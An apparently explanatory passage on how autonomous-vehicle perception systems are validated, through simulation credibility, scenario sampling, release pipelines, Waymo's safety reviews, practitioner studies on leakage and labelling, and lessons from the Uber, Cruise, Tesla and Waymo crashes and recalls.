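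Waymo (2026) presented a larger system, a world model adapted from Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that generates matching camera and lidar data from a road layout, a driving input or a written description. According to Waymo, reconstructions break down when the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one, but its model stays realistic on such routes. Its examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road. The announcement does not compare detector output on real and generated data. That comparison would be hard to make for the elephant, because it needs real lidar recordings of elephants on roads. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* also notes the lack of benchmark results or independent evaluation.

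### How a simulator earns credibility

A team can establish a simulator's credibility by reproducing real tests in it and comparing the results. Suppose it records 200 encounters with pedestrians and simulates each one:

| | Detected in simulation | Missed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in reality | 180 | 4 |
| Missed in reality | 10 | 6 |

The detector's results in simulation match those in reality in 93% of the 200 encounters. But the detector missed 16 pedestrians in reality, and the simulator reproduced only six of those misses. The overall miss rate in simulation is also too low, at 5% instead of 8%. The team should report the simulator's errors separately for misses and for each condition. If all the encounters took place in daylight, the simulator's stated range of validity should exclude night.

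On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted global rules for driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must build a safety case, and according to UN News (2026), their virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria. An amendment proposed that month would require manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

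The UN's earlier guidelines on validating automated driving divide credibility into five properties:

- capability, or what the toolchain can simulate
- accuracy, or how closely it reproduces real data
- correctness, or whether its code and data are sound
- usability, including the training its operators need
- fitness for the particular assessment.

The UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains, but it does not specify how many of the 16 misses a simulator has to reproduce. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft global regulation as based on safety assurance rather than explicit performance metrics, so manufacturers have to propose and defend their own limits.

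Under draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors can test those limits by asking for changes to a scenario's starting conditions or parameter ranges, including at the edge of the operational design domain, as long as the toolchain can handle them. A manufacturer that claims a narrow range of validity therefore has to cover the rest with track and road tests.

### Choosing scenarios

Engineers describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, such as a car speed of 20 to 60 km/h, a walking speed of 3 to 8 km/h and a first clear view at 5 to 40 metres. A concrete scenario fixes every value, and engineers can run only concrete scenarios. A logical scenario with five parameters and ten values for each contains 100,000 concrete scenarios.

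Some test scenarios are impossible to pass. A car travelling at 40 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 13.3 metres to stop. If the pedestrian appears 10 metres ahead, no detector can prevent the collision, and the test should measure how much the car slows before impact.

To estimate a failure rate, testers need to know how often each scenario occurs in traffic. If they sampled scenarios in those proportions, most runs would be easy. Importance sampling draws difficult scenarios more often and gives their results less weight to compensate.

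Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is difficult, and the car fails in 10% of these and in none of the others. The true failure rate is then one in 10,000. In 10,000 runs drawn in natural proportions, testers would expect one failure but might see none or three. If they instead make half the runs difficult, they would expect 500 failures in about 5,000 difficult runs. Each difficult run gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002 / 10,000, which is again one in 10,000. Its standard error is about 4% of that value.

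This precision depends on the testers' assumptions. An ordinary run has a weight of about 2, so a single failure among those runs would triple the estimate. If one encounter in 200 is difficult, rather than one in 1,000, the true rate is five times higher, and more simulation would not reveal this.

### Pedestrian braking by day and night

Track tests drive a real car, with its own cameras and brakes, toward a dummy. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which requires automatic emergency braking on light vehicles. According to AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking*, the system must brake at speeds above 6.2 mph when a collision with a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian is imminent. The car passes the pedestrian tests only if it does not touch the dummy. Tests in which the dummy crosses the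 road go up to about 37 mph, in daylight and in darkness with low and high beams. Separate tests check that the car does not brake hard for a steel plate in the road or for parked cars on either side.

Carmakers have challenged the rule in court. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the standard, but that the September 2029 compliance deadline still stands.

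A pass shows that a particular car can stop in these scenarios. It is weak evidence of reliability, because a car that hits the dummy in 5% of runs has a 60% chance of completing ten runs without hitting it. The dummies are also standardised, so a detector can become better at recognising them than at recognising people.

Clothing can greatly affect test results. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, published night tests of three 2023 car models with a pedestrian dummy in dark or reflective clothing. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while the Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Reflective strips like those on road workers' clothing help human drivers, but they did not reliably help the Honda and the Mazda. SMIRK's novelty detector had a similar weakness with the simulated construction worker.

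### Neural guidance on a real approach

Flight tests expose a runway detector to real haze, vibration and low sun, and precise satellite positioning can supply the ground truth. The FAA and Daedalean used such tests to study whether a neural network that locates the runway in camera images could serve as a backup when satellite navigation fails. Their report describes research and does not approve the system. Daedalean and the avionics company Avidyne later sought certification for PilotEye, a camera-based aid for pilots, while the standard for airborne machine learning was still a draft.

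A flight campaign of practical size can't establish the failure rates that aviation requires. By the 3/p rule, a team flying one approach an hour would need about 300,000 failure-free approaches to support even the level C limit. Flight tests are more useful for checking whether the network makes the same errors in the air as on recorded or simulated approaches.

### How much a simulated mile is worth

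Waymo reports nearly 200 million autonomous miles on real roads and billions in simulation, which it treats as one of three pillars of its safety approach. Researchers who study the gap between simulation and reality are more cautious, and Stocco and colleagues conclude that physical tests remain necessary. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that only 61 of the 235 studies they reviewed measured more than one of sensor correspondence, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even those measurements do not show which differences between simulation and reality would change whether a test passes.

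Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, offer a way to calculate the value of simulated runs. They first run some scenarios in both worlds, then many more in simulation only. If the paired scenarios turn out easier than the rest in simulation, they were probably easier in reality too, and the method corrects the real average accordingly. The gain depends on the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. Even with unlimited simulation, one paired run is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) real runs:

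| Correlation | Maximum worth of one paired run |
|---|---|
| 0.07 | 1.005 real runs |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.995 | 100 |

Luo and colleagues combined 138 real events with 781 simulated ones to estimate a car's average closest distance to another vehicle at intersections. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.995, and the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real events. For a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and simulation barely improved the estimate until they trained a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the robot's commands.

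The driving result probably makes simulation look more accurate than it is. The simulator rebuilt recorded scenes, so the positions of the other vehicles came from the real event, and those positions largely determine the closest distance. Luo and colleagues also estimate averages, which they acknowledge may not capture safety-critical behaviour. If 138 real runs contain no missed pedestrian, nobody can calculate how well simulated misses correlate with real ones.

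Simulated failures are easier to use than simulated successes because engineers can try to reproduce each failure on a track. The successes support an estimate of the failure rate only for conditions that the simulator reproduces. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000 in simulation, but the simulator omits low sun on a dirty windscreen, which causes one additional miss per 10,000 real encounters. The real miss rate is then 11 times the simulated one, and simulating more miles would not reveal the difference.

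## How companies run the pipeline and decide on release

Manufacturers retrain their detectors many times, before and after the first car goes on sale. Each new version needs its own evidence, so companies organise the work as a repeatable pipeline. They collect and label data, train a model, test it, convert it for the car's computer, approve it, release it in stages and use problems found on the road to choose what data to collect next.

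Companies publish few details of their own pipelines, but Automotive SPICE gives a general outline. Carmakers use this assessment model to judge how well their suppliers develop software. Version 4.0, published by the quality management centre of the German car industry association (VDA QMC, 2023), includes four processes for machine learning and one for managing its data.

### From recordings to a candidate release

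The data process requires a system to track where recordings come from and what stage of preparation they have reached. The team sets quality criteria, such as consistent labelling, and checks the data against them, for example by reviewing samples. It then freezes the dataset, labels, labelling rules, training code and settings together as a baseline. If someone corrects 300 boxes and someone else changes a training setting in the same week, the team needs these records to tell which change made the next model worse.

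Before training a model, the team sets the conditions for ending training and a range for each setting it may adjust. It then tests the trained model on data kept out of training. Under Automotive SPICE, the test plan should define scenarios by conditions, such as sunny weather on a gravel road, and state how often each appears in the test data.

Most teams also keep a regression suite, a set of tests run on every candidate to check that it can still do what earlier versions could. The suite usually includes past failures, such as a cyclist whom an earlier version missed. Developers see the results and work to fix the failures, so the suite cannot replace the verification dataset.

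### A higher score with more pedestrians missed at night

Suppose a regression suite contains 10,000 pedestrians, 1,000 of them at night, and the team compares a retrained detector with the current one:

| | Pedestrians | Found by current detector | Found by new detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9,000 | 8,550 (95.0%) | 8,730 (97.0%) |
| Night | 1,000 | 850 (85.0%) | 800 (80.0%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,400 (94.0%) | 9,530 (95.3%) |

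Overall recall rises by 1.3 percentage points, but the new detector misses 200 pedestrians at night instead of 150. A release gate is a condition that a candidate must meet before it can go further. A gate based only on overall recall would let this detector through, but a separate gate for night-time recall would stop it.

If a team splits the test suite by situation, each part needs enough data. With only 100 pedestrians at night, a fall from 85 detected to 80 could easily be chance. If the team has 100 gates, each with a 5% chance of rejecting a detector that is no worse, it should expect about five false rejections per candidate. It can repeat the failed tests on fresh data, but loosening all the gates would also let through detectors that really are worse.

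### Conversion to the vehicle's chip

Developers usually train a network with 16- or 32-bit numbers, but many car chips run faster and use less power with 8-bit ones. If a network's weights lie between −1 and 1, an 8-bit format might store them in steps of 1/127, so a weight of 0.3 becomes 38/127, or 0.2992. Millions of such small changes can shift the output. A pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.95 will probably still be detected after the conversion to 8 bits, but a confidence of 0.51 may drop to 0.49, and with an operating point of 0.5 the system would then miss the pedestrian.

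Automotive SPICE requires separate tests of the trained model and the deployed model, which has been converted to run in the car. It lets the team use different test data for each, which makes it harder to see what the conversion changed. If both were tested on the same 10,000 pedestrians, the deployed model might miss 60 that the trained model found and find 50 that the trained model missed. Recall would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, but engineers would have 60 new misses to examine. Automotive SPICE sets no limit on how far the two models may differ.

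### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, has described its release decisions in more detail than most companies. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that every new software version, major hardware change or significant expansion of the operational design domain needs a readiness review. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), which they call "a methods paper, not a results paper", Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues explain how the company builds the safety case behind these reviews.

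The most specific account is by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, who list twelve approval criteria. Six assess how the car drives:

- how well it avoids collisions that other road users provoke
- its predicted collision rate compared with that of human drivers
- how often it stops or slows improperly
- whether it obeys traffic rules
- how it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists
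- how it handles situations that could cause severe injuries.

The other six cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, requirements verification, the worst plausible effects of known bugs, tracking of remaining risks, and field monitoring.

None of the criteria is a perception benchmark score. Waymo attaches measurable tests to each requirement, so the requirements could include a minimum recall for pedestrians at night, but the paper does not list them. If they include no such minimum, reviewers would see a loss of recall only through its effect on driving. For the first criterion, Waymo runs the candidate software through a set of simulated scenarios and counts collisions and serious injuries, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022).

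The owner of each test method writes a report on the candidate, a committee of senior leaders drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides whether to release the candidate. The board approves the targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to lower a target after a poor result.

The published papers don't make clear how much a missed target matters. In 2023, Favarò and colleagues wrote that missing a target delays approval. The 2025 paper describes a qualitative judgement across all twelve criteria, in which a single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked releases. It omits the numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Waymo would reject a detector like the one in the example.

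Waymo (2025) presents this as the first time any company in the field has published so much detail about its safety processes. Favarò and colleagues also point to Aurora, which has published the structure and topics of its safety case, and to Gatik, which has committed to having its safety assessment validated. These documents show what the companies intend to do and also serve a commercial purpose. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) describes a later Waymo disclosure as another attempt to build trust.

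### Staged rollout and data from the road

Waymo's board also decides how a release enters service. It can exclude denser fog from the approved conditions, release the software to part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage and divide it among cities. Driving under the same rain rules may be riskier in a wetter city, so the company can allow fewer miles there.

A mileage cap limits the harm a bad release can do, but a short trial provides little evidence that the release is safe. After 100,000 miles without a crash, the 3/p rule supports a crash rate below 3 per 100,000 miles. That upper bound is about 16 times the rate of reported crashes that Kalra and Paddock give for human drivers. The first stage of a rollout can reveal gross faults, but evidence of a low crash rate has to come from other sources or accumulate later.

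Cars cannot upload everything they record, so engineers define triggers that save a short clip, such as hard braking, a disagreement between camera and lidar, or a sign that appears in one frame and vanishes in the next. Labellers then mark the clips, and the team adds them to the training data or the regression suite. Because the triggers favour likely failures, as a search for failures does, the share of saved clips that contain a missed pedestrian is not a miss rate. None of these triggers will save a clip of a pedestrian whom every sensor missed and the car passed without braking.

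Retraining on the new clips starts the cycle again. How much of the old evidence a team can keep depends on what has changed:

| Change | Evidence that usually still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Vehicle hazard analysis, checks of unchanged data | All tests of the detector, its monitor and the complete car, and any formal proofs |
| New chip or conversion software | Test results for the trained model | Tests of the deployed model, its timing and the complete car |
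| New city | Results for conditions that both cities share | Analysis of local signs and roads, data coverage, tests in the new city |
| New camera | Hazards and requirements that do not depend on the camera | Nearly everything that involves images |

Since a company cannot repeat years of driving for every release, Favarò and colleagues describe combining tests of the new version with road data from earlier versions that behave similarly enough. They accept that confidence in the results will vary. Calculations by Zhao and colleagues show how much this reuse depends on the belief that the new version is no worse than the old one.

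### What independent assessors check

An Automotive SPICE assessor rates processes on a scale from level 0, where a process is incomplete, to level 5, where the organisation systematically improves it. At level 1, the assessor looks for evidence that the team has achieved the purpose of each process:

| Process | What the team has to produce |
|---|---|
| Data management | A data management system, quality criteria and checked data |
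| Requirements analysis | Requirements for the model and its data, including the expected mix of conditions |
| Architecture | A description of the network, its processing steps and the ranges for its settings |
| Training | A training plan, a dataset and an optimised model |
| Model testing | A test plan, a separate test dataset, and results for the trained and deployed models |

The assessor also checks that the team can trace each requirement to its tests and back. In the earlier example, a team that required 94% recall over all pedestrians could show complete records for a detector that had become worse at night. An assessor might question the requirement, but Automotive SPICE does not set a minimum recall for any condition.

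VDA QMC's *Automotive SPICE® Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2026), a preview of version 4.1 from April, adds explicit pass and fail criteria to the test plan. It also drops the separate task of setting limits on computing resources, which teams now consider when designing the network. VDA QMC (2026) called version 4.1 a minor update in its slides, and its 2026 guidelines for assessors describe it as published.

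The testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case programme in 2025. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors reviewed how Waymo writes claims, finds evidence for them and manages the process, and interviewed staff to check that they follow the written policies. They found that the programme followed an industry guide to assessing safety cases and met an international standard for assurance cases. This is useful evidence that Waymo does what its papers describe. But the account of the audit is Waymo's own, and it does not mention any test of the detector.

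Regulators can also require their approval before release. In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles approved its new operating area in November 2025 and had also approved a new vehicle for driverless use.

### What engineers say about leakage and labels

For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), Babu, Pandey and colleagues interviewed ten engineers from two perception teams at one carmaker, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Two of the engineers designed systems, six prepared data or built and tested models, and two worked in verification. Three of the five researchers work for Volvo Cars, though the paper does not name the carmaker.

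The engineers defined leakage similarly, as identical or very similar data in training and evaluation. Model builders worried about how to split the data, while designers and verification engineers worried about whether it covered every scenario. One designer did not consider leakage at all, because it arises later in development. This division could let leakage go undetected, since a test set can cover every scenario and still consist of streets from the training data.

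All six people working on data and models had encountered leakage, some in academic or personal projects. One had pooled images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Another found recordings of the same place, taken from opposite directions, in both the training and validation sets. Those who had encountered leakage in industry said they caught it in early trials, well before production.

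The study's abstract emphasises suspiciously good results as the way engineers find leakage, but only two of the engineers interviewed gave that answer. More named checks for similar images or nearby locations. Several recommended a fixed evaluation set and an automatic similarity check whenever someone adds data. The study interviewed ten people at one company, so it can't show how common leakage is, and it misses any cases they didn't notice.

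Labelling raises similar problems between companies. For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) held 19 interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes, collecting more than 50 hours of material. From these they derived 18 types of labelling error, of which six concern missing information, five wrong labels and seven inconsistency.

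Many labelling errors start before labelling begins. For example, a list of object classes from the United States did not include trams. Labellers often did not know what the data were for, and one expert objected to guidelines that were 140 pages long. Another said labelling teams repeated their mistakes because they got no feedback.

Four practitioners reviewed the list and found it useful, and one compared it to the catalogues of failure modes that safety engineers already use. Saeeda and colleagues had removed error types that came up three times or fewer, which makes the list easier to use but could leave out rare errors that are dangerous.

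A companion study, *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), looks at the instructions that labellers receive. It identifies five difficulties: rare cases, ambiguity, changing rules, inconsistency and limited resources. Some teams were unsure whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. One team halved its manual reviews to save money, and wrong labels remained in the unchecked data. One expert estimated that repairing such errors costs three times as much as labelling properly from the start.

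Changing the labelling rules can also make a regression test misleading. Suppose a detector finds 950 of 1,000 labelled pedestrians, and a new rule then adds 50 who are barely visible, of whom the detector finds 10. Its recall falls from 95% to 91.4%, although the detector has not changed. To compare an old detector with a new one, the team has to score both on the same version of the labels. Companies in the study keep their guidelines under version control, but interviewees also described informal changes mid-project. The two studies list the same participants, so their agreement doesn't count as independent confirmation.

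### The code behind the leaderboards

Many perception projects begin with published research code. *From Leaderboard to Deployment* (Camara, Adams and Givigi, 2026) examined 178 code repositories for detectors on the KITTI and nuScenes leaderboards, using programs that search code for likely errors and security weaknesses without running it. Only 13 repositories (7.3%) had no critical errors and no high-severity security issues. The same share used continuous integration or deployment, in which software automatically checks or releases each change.

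Some of the problems could directly affect perception. In 69 repositories, the code caught an error and carried on without reporting it. In a car, that could hide a failed lidar reading while the rest of the system kept running. In 144 repositories, the code loaded model files in a way that could let a tampered file run harmful commands.

These tools also raise false alarms. For instance, the security checker flagged the words "train" and "predicted" as possible passwords, though only as low-severity issues. The error checker can report a library as missing because it isn't installed on the computer running the check. The 7.3% therefore depends partly on the tools and on a strict definition, under which one critical error disqualifies a repository.

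Researchers write code to show that a method works, and a carmaker may rewrite all of it before putting the method in a vehicle. The study does not show how many of these faults reach a car, but it gives a supplier good reason to inspect a leaderboard detector before building on it. The supplier should not rely on a repository's popularity instead, because Camara and colleagues found no significant correlation between its number of GitHub stars and its number of errors.

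## What accidents, recalls, fleet data and clinical trials have shown

Crashes and recalls after release reveal problems that testing missed. A good investigation identifies the assumption that failed and often a test that would have exposed it. Perception failures need to be separated carefully from other causes, because in most serious crashes the detector, the planner and at least one person all contributed.

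### The pedestrian Uber's car kept reclassifying

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

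*Blind Spot*, a summary of the investigation, reports that the car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and its lidar then detected her repeatedly. But the software kept changing its classification of her between car, bicycle and "other", and each change reset the tracking. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 4.2 metres in three seconds, which is easy to measure. Just after a reset, however, the software had only one position and could not calculate a speed, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

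The car had enough time to stop. A car travelling at 44 mph that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 37 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.9 seconds without braking.

The planner made the collision worse by delaying braking. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms were making its cars brake hard unnecessarily. Immediate braking could no longer have prevented the collision, but it would have more than halved the impact speed.

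The operator was looking at her phone until about a second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one in October 2017.

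The perception software wrongly assumed that an object with a new label was a new object and that pedestrians cross at crosswalks. A metamorphic test could have exposed the first assumption. Testers would replay a recording of someone crossing, change the label every few frames without changing the positions, and check that the predicted path hardly changed. A test track run with a dummy pushing a bicycle across the road away from junctions would have exposed both assumptions, along with the braking delay. Recall might have been excellent if any label counted as correct, since the software reported an object there for most of the approach.

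### The pedestrian under the Cruise car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise commissioned a technical review from the engineering firm Exponent. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact. The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which it was programmed to pull over. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors that led the car to pull over: it failed to detect the pedestrian's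 location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and determined its own position incorrectly.

All three are perception errors in the broad sense, because the system was wrong about the car or its surroundings. The system was also designed to treat an object database with no person in it as meaning that nobody was there, which is dangerous just after the car has hit someone it was tracking.

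Ordinary test images would probably not reveal the problem, since few show a person under a bumper. A simple simulation could have revealed it without such images. Testers could have deleted the pedestrian from the object database at the moment of impact and observed what the car did next. If it drove on, the team could have required it to stay still after any contact with a person until someone had checked the scene.

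The published evidence is not enough to diagnose the detector more closely. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash from the public documents, describes a 109-page legal review and an 86-page technical review. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that the technical review is heavily redacted.

### Tesla's monitor for poor visibility

The US regulator NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that drivers are supposed to supervise at all times, detects when its cameras' visibility is too poor. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 and introduced a runtime monitor to detect degraded camera vision.

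NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, covers nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

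The detector and the monitor therefore failed together. The driver, the third safeguard, needed a warning early enough to act on. At 60 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 92 metres to stop, so a warning less than 3.4 seconds before the car would reach a stationary vehicle comes too late.

Tesla started work on an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA estimates that its engineering analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, and the agency is examining six more incidents.

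Testing the monitor as well as the detector on progressively degraded inputs could have exposed the weakness, but such tests need a stated visibility limit to test against. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, quotes a company post saying that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions".

In the letter, NHTSA asks for much of the evidence that a safety case for such a monitor should contain, including the alarm thresholds, the counts of missed and false alarms, the number of training and test examples for each condition linked to the crashes, and the detection distances in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. The investigation was still open in early December 2026, and NHTSA had not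 concluded that the cars have a safety defect.

### Waymo's recalls

In the United States, a software update that corrects a safety defect counts as a recall, and the manufacturer must file a report with NHTSA. Six of Waymo's reports describe these failures:

| Filed | Cars | What the cars did | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Hit a pickup that was being towed backwards at an angle | Prediction of its motion |
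| June 2024 | 672 | Hit a utility pole at low speed | Perception and map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates and chains | Detection or the response to it |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | Prediction and planning |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Entered flood water | Response to a detected hazard |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Recognition, priorities or both |

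A Waymo car hit a utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to hold for the collision to occur. The pole was inside the road boundary with no hard edge marked on the map, the perception system had given it a low "damage score", it was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby made the car steer clear. The perception system had therefore detected the pole but underestimated how serious a collision with it would be.

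*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024) asks how such a score got through reviews, simulation and road tests. One possible answer is that no test combined all four conditions. Five tests can cover every pair of values for four yes-or-no conditions without including the case where all four are true. Testing the damage score directly on poles, trees and bollards would not have required all four conditions to occur together.

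Waymo's cars also collided with gates and chains. NHTSA cited seven of these collisions, and Waymo reported nine others, none of which caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to how the car detected the object or how it responded, but gives no figure for either. If a dataset has no labels for chains, missing one does not lower a detector's measured recall. Adding labels only partly solves this, because IoU works badly for thin objects. If a taut chain is 3 centimetres thick and the predicted box is 2 centimetres too high, the IoU is only 0.2. Driving the car at real gates and chains on a track avoids both problems.

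The school-bus failure began with a software release that Waymo deployed widely in September 2025. Waymo's cars already had a feature meant to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and the release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software could then classify a car that was stopping or had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and make the car drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Better detection of school buses would not have prevented this. A closed-loop regression test with a stopped bus could have caught the error before release, because the error came from the interaction between the old feature and the new predictor.

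Waymo validated a fix to stop its cars from passing school buses and finished installing it on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the installation was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The validation may have covered the fault the engineers found but not every reason a car might pass a bus.

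Two other recalls also concern how the car used its perception output. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) identifies the cause as a wrong prediction of how the towed pickup would move. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that, in the flood, the car detected potentially impassable water on a 40 mph road and continued at reduced speed. The design was based on the assumption that slowing down was safe when the car could not tell whether the road was passable. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain to exclude times and places with a higher risk of such floods.

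The freeway recall involves perception more directly. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the software failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Tests with cones alone would check recognition, but testers would also need to place another hazard beside the cones to check which one the car avoids.

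Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports a further recall in November after robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes 11 times.

These cases also show that cars in a fleet can repeat a mistake because, unlike human drivers, they all run the same software. A second Waymo car hit the same towed pickup a few minutes after the first, and seven cars entered closed lanes at the same roadworks on the same day. Those seven entries are close to one independent trial for estimating a failure rate, although each one put road workers in danger.

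### What public incident data leave out

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not trigger a crash report. Waymo found its first known case of such illegal passing through its own monitoring, while schools found many others. Claims Journal reports that the Austin school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

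A company can report only the crashes it knows about, so a raw count of reports can make the company with better records look worse. Waymo owns its cars and can inspect them after every trip, but Tesla's cars belong to its customers. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and investigators believe this could have led to under-reporting.

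Companies may also leave out important facts. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise repeats this allegation in its statement on the external reviews.

Redactions remove more detail. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, which appears to be a copy of the utility-pole report, gives the car's speed as 8 mph, but the exact day and street names are redacted. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes redactions in the record of a fatal crash, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem. Without a description of the events, an outsider usually cannot tell whether perception failed, even when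 the record shows that driver assistance was engaged.

Even complete crash reports would not give a detector's miss rate. Suppose a detector misses 900 pedestrians in daylight and 100 in fog. Pedestrians in daylight usually see the car and step back, so only one miss in 900 leads to a crash, compared with one in ten in fog. The public record would contain one daylight crash and ten in fog, although 90% of the misses happened in daylight. An engineer could correctly conclude from the record that misses do the most harm in fog, but would get the wrong answer by using it to estimate miss rates.

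Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would at least show how much driving the nine crashes came from.

### Driverless and human crash rates

Waymo publishes the mileage of its driverless cars, so researchers can calculate their crash rate. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) did this in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They took the crashes from NHTSA's public reports up to January 2025 and compared the rates with human crash rates for the same locations, road types and vehicle types.

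Driverless cars had significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury than the human benchmark. The largest difference was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and crashes with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Kusano and colleagues found no significant increase in any of the 11 crash types they examined. Deaths are too rare to compare at this mileage, since human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles at the rate Kalra and Paddock used.

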